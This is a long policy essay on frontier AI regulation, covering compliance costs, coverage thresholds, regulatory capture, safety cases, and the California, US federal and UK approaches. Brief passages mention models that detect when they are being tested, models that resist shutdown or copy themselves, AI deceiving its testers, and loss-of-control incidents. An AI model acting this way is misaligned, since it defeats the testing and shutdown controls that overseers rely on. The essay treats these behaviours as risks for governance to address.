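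Safe harbour gives developers the most protection and leaves victims worst off. Ball's proposal would exempt certified developers from many claims over users' misuse. A narrower law could spare a developer punitive damages for any hazard it had honestly described and addressed in a filed safety case. Victims would still be compensated for their losses, but developers would be deterred somewhat less. Developers would also have a reason to list every imaginable hazard, and reviewers would have to find the serious ones among hundreds. The protection would therefore have to depend on what the company did about a hazard, so the parties would again argue in court over whether it took reasonable care.

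Rules that protect only private filings would have changed little in California's case, because much of the state's evidence was already on OpenAI's website. They could even make matters worse by protecting what a developer tells an agency but not what it tells the public. A legislature that also wants developers to publish incident reports would have to give those reports some protection, perhaps by barring their use as proof of fault while letting plaintiffs use the underlying logs.

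## Compliance costs and the advantage of large firms

Even if a law protects frank safety documents, a developer still has to pay the engineers, lawyers and auditors who produce them. A large company can easily afford this, but a small one may not be able to. Critics of AI regulation suspect that large companies lobby for costly rules to keep rivals out.

### Fixed costs and costs that grow with use

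Some compliance costs hardly depend on a developer's size. Every covered company needs people to write its safety framework, keep records and answer regulators, and it has to pay an auditor where the law requires an audit. Testing costs recur with each new model, however many people use it. Monitoring costs grow with use, because there is more activity to check.

Suppose a law requires a safety framework, incident reports, a yearly audit and monitoring. A developer hires 16 people at $500,000 each, including overheads, and pays an auditor $2 million, so its fixed cost is $10 million a year. It also spends 40 percent of its revenue on running its models and monitors half of that computing. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers, as OpenAI estimates for its own system, it costs the developer 4 percent of revenue. Apart from OpenAI's estimate, the figures in this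 example are invented.

| | Small developer | Developer at California's revenue line | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 million | $500 million | $20 billion |
| Fixed cost | $10 million (20%) | $10 million (2%) | $10 million (0.05%) |
| Monitoring | $2 million (4%) | $20 million (4%) | $800 million (4%) |

A real company with $20 billion in revenue would spend more than $10 million on staff and audits because it has more models to cover, but it would not spend 400 times as much as the small company. Monitoring costs the large developer far more, but it takes the same share of both companies' revenue. Even monitoring has a fixed cost, since someone has to build the detectors before the first request arrives.

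### Published estimates

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a detailed estimate of compliance costs for large models. The nonprofit wanted to persuade EU negotiators that strict rules would cost little, and it priced the European Parliament's text, the most demanding version then under negotiation. It assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would test each model for three months, and that testing would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute.

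| | Model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Model trained with 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | €363,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €1.4 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €2 billion |
| Compliance as a share of total | 1.34% | 0.07% |

These percentages are low partly because the investment includes buying chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. For a model at 10²⁵ operations, The Future Society put the investment at €234 million and compliance at just under €1 million, or about 0.4 percent. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of official answers about the law, puts the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros. If training costs €30 million, compliance adds about 3 percent.

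The Future Society's allowance for outside evaluation also looks small now. At the salaries it assumed, Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI would cost between €400,000 and €850,000, roughly one to two times the whole allowance for the largest model. Apollo is only one of OpenAI's four assessors.

The line for documents and quality management comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment for its proposed AI Act, which covered high-risk uses of AI, not frontier models. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also counted the cost of setting up a quality management system, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff called this "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Both positions are reasonable, since an established manufacturer probably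 has such a system and a two-year-old start-up probably doesn't. Intellera (2022), a study of small European firms, warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple them, though few of those firms would ever train a frontier model.

Much less is known about the cost of complying with the American state laws. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so nobody yet knows what an auditor will charge.

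The 20 percent figure for monitoring comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the August statement explaining its training pause. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and send anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power, so the amount needed varies a good deal between workloads. OpenAI had a reason to publicise the figure because it was trying to show that it took the Hugging Face breach seriously. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the total computing power used for monitoring can't be calculated, because OpenAI did not say how much of its computing it monitors.

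A spokesperson said at the time that the cost reflected internal research and that customers would not pay it. OpenAI has since begun monitoring all customer use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. This cost now rises with sales, so a competitor that skips monitoring could undercut OpenAI on price. That is a good argument for a rule that applies to all developers.

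Accidents also cost money. Experts interviewed for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power alone to investigate the breach. Even the low figure is more than twice The Future Society's estimate of the total compliance cost for the largest model.

### Who falls inside the coverage thresholds

Legislators mostly deal with fixed costs by exempting small developers. The size tests they and others have chosen differ in what they measure.

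| Law or proposal | Size test |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, heaviest duties | More than 10²⁵ operations in training |
| California and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Very large models, plus either $500 million a year from AI or $1 billion a year spent on AI research |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | More than $1 billion a year spent on AI research |

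OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have revenue far above $500 million, so each faces the heaviest state duties once it trains a model above 10²⁶ operations. In the example, the revenue threshold limits fixed costs to 2 percent of revenue for any company with those duties. The EU's test depends only on the model, so a start-up with $50 million in revenue and one very large model could face the 20 percent burden. Smaller providers aren't entirely exempt in Europe, since the code of practice has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

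California's revenue test works poorly for a company that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet. Such a company could train a model as capable as OpenAI's and still avoid the state's heaviest duties. The research-spending test in Anthropic's framework, which Baker Botts describes, would cover it.

Compute thresholds also cover more companies as chips get cheaper. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. By then, many of these models will be well behind the frontier.

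A model trained with little compute may still turn out to be dangerous. If training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the state laws impose no duties on its developer, whatever the model can do. In the EU, the European Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and it says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Designation takes time, which matters most if the developer has published the weights.

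### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover companies that spend heavily on AI research instead of trying to identify dangerous models by their size. Ball, who also proposed the safe harbour for certified developers, joined the White House science office after writing the paper.

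One objection to regulating by training compute is that it no longer tracks ability closely. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding because it had learned to reason at length before answering. It would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, the California bill vetoed that month. Such models also do better when given more time to think, which a count of training operations doesn't capture.

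It is hard to decide which operations to count. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations for the main stage of training and 1 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, a total just under the American threshold. If it also uses 0.7 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data, counting those operations puts the model over the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about failed training runs and about models that keep learning after release. Two states could set the same threshold but cover different models because they answer these questions differently.

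They also doubt that the law should decide whom it covers by testing for dangerous abilities, because a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for them. This is a serious objection to relying on companies' own tests, but it is weaker when a government agency does the testing, as under the June executive order's classified benchmark, if developers have to take part.

The paper's strongest argument concerns risks that don't belong to any one model. A spy might steal a training method, an insider might sabotage a safety system, or a company might quietly abolish the committee that could stop a release. The paper compares AI with banking, where a change in the firm's conduct can quickly make a sound product risky, and contrasts it with drugs, which seldom become more dangerous after they are made. The Hugging Face breach, a year after the paper appeared, fits this argument well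 because OpenAI's test environment and the speed of its staff mattered as well as the model.

Regulating companies rather than individual models would also avoid arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one. A covered developer would report regularly on the abilities and behaviour it had found in all its models, and would file extra reports before any decision likely to raise the risk substantially.

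A company could split its research budget among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. However, their sample clause counts only research aimed at models with broad abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and they don't discuss the problem that lawyers could dispute this phrase as much as engineers dispute how to count operations.

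The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to small companies. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, and it applies even more strongly to a test based on spending, which is not based on the model at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they don't have a very good answer for models behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight.

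A law can also use model size to decide which companies it covers and then regulate the whole company. They call this a sensible intermediate step, and California did roughly this two months later.

### Do large developers want to shut out rivals?

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, thinks the public should suspect AI companies of seeking regulation to protect themselves from competition. In September 2026, after Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulations and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion. A commentary on Mondaq reports that he called this "moat digging". Days later, according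 to 杨's Chinese news report *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度*, he told Fox News that companies frighten Washington and then ask for rules that they can comply with.

The idea has a long history in economics. The FTC's *Seoul International Competition Forum Remarks* (2025), an earlier Ferguson speech, cites George Stigler's 1971 paper on economic regulation, which argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Some smaller AI developers agree. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, described Amodei's plan as one of a string of efforts by incumbents to shape the rules. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, an opinion piece in a partisan newsletter, calls mandatory outside audits "a textbook regulatory moat".

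AI companies' support for regulation has been mixed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later endorsed Illinois's SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", though both bills called for outside audits. Anthropic backed SB 53, while industry groups complained about its fines. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that when the EU published its code of practice, Microsoft, OpenAI and the much smaller French developer Mistral said they would follow it, while Meta declined. These responses do not fit well with the idea that the code protects large firms from smaller competitors.

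Large developers have generally accepted rules that cost them little. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, designed to fit the state laws, at about the time SB 315 passed, so endorsing the bill added few expenses. It opposes federal approval of releases, which would delay its own products. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would more likely want licensing, which Altman supported in 2023. Amodei is the main exception, but the agency he proposes would have power only over frontier developers.

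The size tests weaken the simplest version of Ferguson's charge, because Anthropic's framework, like the state laws, would exempt the start-ups that a moat is supposed to keep out. Capital is also a much larger obstacle than compliance for anyone trying to reach the frontier. By The Future Society's figures, a developer would need €2 billion to build a model at 10²⁶ operations and €1.4 million to comply. Ferguson said in August that competition among model developers looked healthy and that he worried more about chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

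Regulation could favor the largest firms if officials base the standard on what OpenAI and Anthropic already do. A growing rival would have to copy their procedures once the rules apply to it, even if it has a better method. An antitrust waiver would add to their advantage by letting the leading firms settle those procedures among themselves. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said he saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with rivals.

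### Ranking the mechanisms by entry barrier

The mechanisms below are ordered from the highest barrier to the lowest for a hypothetical start-up with $50 million in revenue, $10 million in monthly costs and one frontier model, assuming no size test exempts it. The order is a judgement, since few real prices are available.

1. Compulsory insurance against catastrophe. In the earlier example, $10 billion of cover cost $700 million a year, or 14 times this company's revenue. A mutual that charged by size would lower the barrier a great deal.
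2. Prior approval. The start-up can't sell its only model while it waits, and a six-month delay would cost it $60 million. An established rival can go on selling its older models.
3. A safety case without prior approval. The company needs specialists who can argue from test results to an acceptable risk, but it can release the model in the meantime.
4. Annual independent audits. Much of the fee is fixed, and with few qualified auditors the price could be high.
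5. Fixed technical requirements. Encrypting weights is cheap, and monitoring grows with use. An isolated training cluster that can withstand a highly capable model is a large expense before the first sale.
6. Capability thresholds. Every developer pays for tests, but only those whose models reach the threshold pay for more. A start-up with a very capable model could then face any of the duties above.
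7. Public disclosure. A few people can write the documents.
8. Liability and halt powers. These cost almost nothing until something goes wrong, and a start-up with few assets can't pay large damages anyway. That makes entry easy, but it also gives a small company with a dangerous model the weakest reason to be careful.

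## Which mechanism fits which state of knowledge

Even a mechanism that every developer can afford won't work if the people running it don't know enough. The table lists what somebody has to know for each mechanism to work. The last column is a judgement of how much of that knowledge anyone has for frontier AI.

| Mechanism | What somebody must know | Who must know it | Does anyone know it yet? |
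|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | What the company does and what its tests found | The developer | Mostly |
| Process certification | Whether staff follow the company's procedures | The auditor | Yes, where the company keeps good records |
| Halt power | Whether a particular model is dangerous now | The official who signs the order | Sometimes, usually after an incident |
| Liability | Whether the model caused the harm | Victims and the court | Often for a break-in that left logs, seldom for a weapon |
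| Insurance | How often a loss happens and how large it is | The insurer | For routine errors, not for catastrophes |
| Capability thresholds | Which test result signals a dangerous ability | Whoever sets the threshold and runs the test | Partly, because tests miss abilities |
| Fixed technical requirements | Which safeguard works for every covered company | The regulator, in advance | For securing weights, not for controlling behaviour |
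| Safety case | Why this system is safe enough, and whether the argument is sound | The developer, then the reviewer | For models too weak to do great harm |
| Prior approval | Whether the evidence justifies going ahead | The regulator, before release or training | Only as far as the tests or the safety case allow |

Disclosure requires the least knowledge because a developer can accurately describe a policy that doesn't work. A safety case requires much more, since the developer must understand its system well enough to argue that it is safe, and the reviewer must understand it well enough to challenge that argument. The less demanding mechanisms can produce knowledge for the others. Incident reports, for example, could give insurers a loss record and show testers which abilities they had missed.

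### What a regulator can measure

Regulators faced this problem long before AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a company's work into planning, acting and producing results, and classifies rules by the stage at which the government steps in. A technology-based rule prescribes an action, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney. A performance-based rule limits the result, such as the tonnes of sulphur the chimney emits, and lets the company choose the method. A management-based rule requires the company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them.

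Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best choice depends on whether the regulator can measure results and whether the companies are alike. If officials can measure results cheaply, they can regulate performance. If they can't, but the companies are similar, they may be able to require the same technology of all of them. Management-based rules fit when results are hard to measure and companies differ. The United States regulates meat plants this way because inspectors can't test every piece of meat for bacteria and plants vary. Each plant must identify the points where contamination could occur and control them.

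Frontier AI mostly falls into the category suited to management-based regulation, because nobody can observe a one in ten million risk of catastrophe, and developers' methods differ and change quickly. SB 53's safety frameworks and ISO/IEC 42001 are both management-based. A safety case also requires the developer to argue that its plan will achieve a result that nobody can measure directly.

There is some evidence that management-based rules work. Lori Bennear (2007) studied American states that made factories plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals. Factories in those states cut their toxic releases more than comparable factories elsewhere, although the effect faded after about six years. But officials could see whether the planning had helped because factories already had to report their releases every year. There is no comparable measure of a developer's catastrophic risk, so a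 regulator might not notice poor plans until something went wrong.

### Schuett and colleagues' path from principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad duties and make them more specific as practice settles. A law might at first require only that developers reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how developers met that duty, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. The paper suggests safety cases as one way for regulators to get the information they need, and suggests that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

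Schuett and colleagues would decide how specific to make each requirement separately, based mainly on how well experts understand the risk, whether they know which behaviour reduces it, and how much companies need legal certainty. Applying these criteria to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper, they found some ready for fairly specific rules. For instance, companies have long run programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, so a regulator could copy what works. Security fell in the middle, partly because national security agencies know a lot about preventing theft. Rules on capability thresholds, misuse monitoring and training data would stay abstract because best practice was still missing or changing.

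Schuett and colleagues name three conditions that might justify a heavier use of rules:

- Adequate safety measures exist, and officials can turn them into requirements.
- People outside the leading companies, such as academics, can develop safety measures about as well as the companies can.
- Legal certainty is a main aim of the policy.

Schuett and colleagues thought in 2024 that these conditions did not yet hold in general, though officials could already write specific rules for some measures. Companies may also game detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which installed software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

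American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles. The rules had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and still seemed too burdensome, so from the 1990s the regulator relied less on them. Nuclear officials started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology first. An AI regulator starts with less expertise than the industry, which is a good reason to begin with principles.

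The proposal depends heavily on regulators being able to judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can prescribe them. This is plausible, because an editor can often find a hole in an argument that she couldn't have written. But a European regulator couldn't tell Leveson whether companies' risk calculations were reasonable. If regulators can't judge a company's argument, a broad principle leaves the company to decide for itself what is safe.

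Schuett and colleagues also assume that only a few rich companies would have to cope with vague duties. That will be less true if more than 200 models pass the American compute threshold by 2030, as some analysts expect.

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the first papers on safety cases for AI, suggested that regulators could turn safety arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues, specialists from older industries, object that a safety case is a changing document about one system, and that turning it into a fixed template removes the flexibility that justified it. This is a good objection to copying whole arguments, but not to the minimum set of common safeguards that Buhl and colleagues suggest.

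### California's change of course

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) treats limited knowledge as a reason to gather more evidence. It starts from what an international panel of scientists called the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on thin evidence may choose useless measures, but one that waits may act too late. The report recommends policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of harmful events.

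The California AI policy report did not support or oppose any bill, but it rejected the idea that officials must wait for harm before acting. It points out that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode, and that governments can likewise draw on simulations and the history of other industries. Citing the energy industry, whose own documents recorded the risks of climate change, it argues that officials should rely on companies' expertise but have independent experts check their claims. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* notes that Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, had prominently opposed SB 1047, yet the report said the cost of inaction could be "extremely high".

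SB 53 became law without requiring independent audits, a gap that Bommasani and colleagues had pointed to. They reported new evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested, so a developer could honestly publish a reassuring but wrong result.

After the summer's cyberattacks, Newsom moved beyond disclosure and asked state agencies on 18 September how to require outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks, a shutdown capability and wider incident reporting. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that some of these measures were in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Advocates of stricter regulation also want to lower the threshold for reporting incidents so that attacks like the summer's would have to be reported.

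The agencies' response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state set baseline standards and that independent bodies test models throughout training and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The four outside advisers included none of the 2025 report's leaders or lead writers, though one adviser, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, had reviewed the earlier draft. When he announced the recommendations, Newsom criticised President Trump for leaving regulation to the companies, although Newsom's SB 53 lets each company write much of the standard it must meet.

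California still doesn't know which tests show that a model is safe. Under a state proposal, licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would shift much of the work of figuring out how to test models from officials to verifiers. However, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The recommendations therefore ask the state to consider assigning evaluations itself. The legislature would have to approve any of these measures.

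### When specialists expect convincing safety cases

Survey evidence on when developers will be able to write convincing safety cases is thin. Only two specialists, Clymer and one who stayed anonymous, answered an informal email survey from around the end of 2025. Clymer thought companies could already give high assurance that their models would not provide criminals with catastrophic help with biological or chemical weapons, because the safeguards on some models had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by skilled testers. He expected it to take at least five years before companies could give high assurance against extinction-level threats from AI far beyond human ability.

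The anonymous specialist stressed that a general-purpose model would need many safety cases because people use it for so many things. The specialist also thought that a claim such as "the system is safe" should come with a level of confidence, which is hard to work out.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that developers are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases within four years, because they would need security that can resist the most capable attackers and reliable protection against models that secretly work against them. Buhl and colleagues thought rudimentary safety cases were already possible in 2024 but that safety cases for future systems would require research breakthroughs. A few people who work on AI safety made these judgements before the incidents of 2026.

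Clymer still thinks developers could become more than 90 percent confident that a superhuman system is safe, given a couple of years of careful research. They would start with a system they had good reason to trust, have it help build and check a slightly more capable one, and repeat. Small doubts would add up over these steps. If each of ten steps had an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, the developer could be about 90 percent confident at the end, but only about 74 percent confident if the chance were 3 percent. A first system that deceived its testers would undermine every later step. Clymer does not think 90 percent would be enough assurance for a technology this dangerous.

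### The argument for stricter proof

If nobody can yet show that frontier AI systems are safe, a government could forbid them until somebody can. *Affirmative Safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) similarly proposes that developers of high-risk AI must present evidence that their activities keep risks below acceptable levels. Supporters of this approach argue that the developer chose to create the risk and has the best access to the system, so if even the developer can't explain why the system is safe, the public has no good reason to accept it. The argument is strongest for irreversible harm, because nobody can learn from the mistake and try again.

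Such a rule would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. In the earlier invented example, delaying a safe model cost $100 million a month in lost benefits, so a year's delay would cost $1.2 billion. That delay is worth it only if the chance of the feared accident is above 6 percent for an accident causing $20 billion in damage, or above 0.12 percent for a $1 trillion catastrophe. If developers needed five years to produce a convincing case, as Clymer expects for the most extreme systems, these thresholds would rise to 30 percent and 0.6 percent.

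These figures assume that the delay prevents the harm altogether. If there were an even chance that another developer, perhaps in another country, would cause the same harm anyway, the required probabilities would double. The rule would also have to cover models that developers have not released.

A strict rule could also make safety cases worse. Greenblatt fears that writing a safety case makes researchers argue that a model is safe when they should be looking for danger. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers in older industries use the document to collect evidence about risk throughout development, not merely to defend the finished product. But a company that can't sell a model until a reviewer approves it has an even stronger reason to write a persuasive document. Requiring proof therefore makes most sense for a few very capable models, and only with reviewers who can reject a persuasive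 but weak case.

### Signs that would justify a change

Few laws specify what evidence would lead a government to tighten or loosen its approach. Officials or outside researchers could observe all of the signs suggested below.

| What they would see | What it would support |
|---|---|
| An incident shows that a developer's account of its safeguards was wrong | Adding outside checks or a reviewed safety case to disclosure |
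| Separate laboratories test the same model and agree, and users later find no dangerous ability that the tests missed | Writing a capability threshold into law |
| Several developers' safety cases rely on the same safeguard, and it withstands outside attacks over several generations of models | A fixed rule requiring that safeguard |
| Companies that obey a rule keep having the accidents it should prevent | Replacing the rule with a safety case |
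| Competing insurers inspect the same developer and quote similar prices | Compulsory insurance |
| Investigators can usually trace harm to a particular model | Relying more on liability |
| Reviewers find most of the flaws in trial safety cases | Requiring approval before release |

Some of these signs have already appeared. In September, OpenAI mistakenly believed that its training environment was isolated, which is evidence for outside checks. There is less evidence for the changes that depend on better tests or reviewers.

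A regulator could measure reviewers' skill before giving them the power to approve models. It could pay specialists to write trial safety cases, plant a serious flaw in some of them, and see how many the reviewers catch. Suppose one real case in ten has a fatal flaw and reviewers accept every sound case. If they miss half the flaws, one accepted case in 19 is dangerous. If they miss only a tenth, the figure is one in 91. The regulator could also use these tests to decide whom to hire.

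## How existing and proposed regimes combine the mechanisms

Even skilled reviewers would work alongside published reports, auditors, courts and sometimes insurers. One of these mechanisms can supply what another needs, replace it, or block it.

Disclosure supplies courts with evidence. California's suit over the Hugging Face breach accuses OpenAI of testing models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The state can argue this more easily because OpenAI published some of what its safeguards had missed. SB 53, California's disclosure law, adds to this evidence by requiring developers to publish reports. Members of the public can't sue a developer merely for breaking that law, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence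 Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but an injured person can quote those reports in an ordinary negligence claim.

Dean Ball's proposed safe harbour would exempt certified developers from liability. Pressure from the certifier's standard would replace pressure from the threat of lawsuits, so a weak standard would leave developers under less pressure than they are today.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting requirements but might leave a state's shutdown power in place. California could then have the power to halt a model but lack the audits and rapid reports that would help its officials decide when to use it. Federal officials would receive reports under the bill, but California would depend on them to share the information.

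### California's combined design

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency published in November, is the fullest plan so far for combining these mechanisms. The 85-page report's recommendations have no legal force, but Newsom called it "a template" for federal rules when he presented it in Washington on 18 November.

Eight days earlier, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, had named three things California still needed: better outside evaluation, fuller incident reporting and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their successors. The state's plan deals with all three.

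The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency. State-licensed verifiers would test every large frontier developer against them, and the state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or technical skill, according to CalMatters. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode that supports the plan, Rob Wiblin adds that the company would have to prove its compliance. If it couldn't, a court could bar it from developing any more models until it did.

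A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer must show that the system is acceptably safe, not just that it meets set standards. Under California's plan, a developer that met every standard would have done its duty even if the standards omitted a serious danger. Officials writing the standards could start from drafts by a group called Guidelight AI Standards, which Wiblin says the report cites with approval.

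The plan would require developers to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, so the Hugging Face breach would have been reportable. It would cut the deadline for most reports from 15 days to 48 hours. It would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would cover many of the outside red-teamers whom SB 53 leaves out.

Each company would need a tested plan for shutting down its models, and a verifier would check it. The tests would have to cover models that resist shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere, and outsiders who gain access to the shutdown controls. If a company failed to contain an imminent danger, officials could order a shutdown. UA.News reports that they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer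 could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

The plan's most unusual part deals with AI that designs AI. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that AI systems use for AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. If a company had 200,000 chips and let AI systems use 60,000 for research, a 20 percent cap would cut that to 40,000. But if the company doubled its chips the next year, the same cap would allow 80,000, more than before the cap. To prevent this, officials would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the amount of computing power instead. Wiblin also warns that the law must define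 AI research carefully, or companies will relabel the work.

The plan leaves some hard choices to the legislature. In *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), a collection of supporters' reactions, Charlie Bullock of LawAI praises the plan but notes that it doesn't settle who selects and pays the verifiers. Verifiers' computing costs matter as well as their fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of tokens METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. A developer that controls a verifier's computing budget can limit the amount of testing, even if the verifier chooses the tests.

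AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, welcomed a change to the coverage threshold. Under the change, a company that spends heavily on AI research would count as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The threshold would then cover companies that have raised billions but have little to sell.

The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to enact much of the plan. He named standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but Wiblin points out that Becerra did not mention the cap. A law passed next year would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses, or pass it by simple majority in a special session and wait about three months after the session ends. Wiblin expects companies to challenge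 such a law for restricting free speech, reaching beyond California's borders and denying developers due process in a shutdown.

Some preparation has already begun. Newsom's September order moved the deadline for verifier criteria under SB 813 from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The new law would still have to make verifiers compulsory.

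### Washington's voluntary approach

The federal government relies mainly on developers' cooperation. Executive Order 14409, signed in June, gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified benchmark and the voluntary scheme for giving officials early access to models. President Trump nearly issued the order in May, but the White House withdrew it over worries that it would slow innovation, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This may deter criminals, but it puts no duty on the developers whose models they use.

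On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. No one can sue to enforce the accord itself, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. But if a company falsely told the public that it was keeping its promises, a state could sue it for misleading consumers, much as California is suing OpenAI.

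The government's one forceful intervention, its use of export controls against Anthropic in June, came from outside this voluntary scheme. Slaughter and May's account shows that the process was improvised, and a developer with a good safety case would not have known where to send it. Amazon had raised concerns about one of Anthropic's models, and the Treasury Secretary, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing, reportedly dealt with them.

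Federal officials have also argued for more than a year over whether to override state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, as TIME reported, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so a general override needs an act of Congress.

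The main argument for a federal override of state laws is that one release affects the whole country and a single rule is easier to follow. From January, a developer will face different reporting deadlines in California and New York. The argument against an override depends on what would replace the state laws. The 2025 proposal offered no federal safety rules in exchange, while the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's AEGIS draft would at least add some. The Carnegie Endowment also sees California's law as an experiment that could provide evidence for federal policy, and an early override would end it.

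Illinois avoids part of this conflict with its clause accepting a federal law that has equally strict audits. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to pass an override before the session ends in January and that the next Congress would struggle to find the votes. However, he advocates for California's plan and relies partly on what people in Washington tell him.

### Britain's voluntary testing

Britain has more experience than most countries in testing frontier models, but no British law requires developers to take part. The government's AI Security Institute tests models before release if their developers agree. According to Mondaq, Anthropic became the first developer to withhold a major model from this testing when it did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1.

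In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused". It recommended AI legislation, an independent oversight body and a legal basis for the institute's work. OpenAI has also asked for AI-specific rules in Britain, with a central role for the institute. The government has hinted at a bill for some time but had not published a consultation by mid-September. A bill may cover much more than frontier models.

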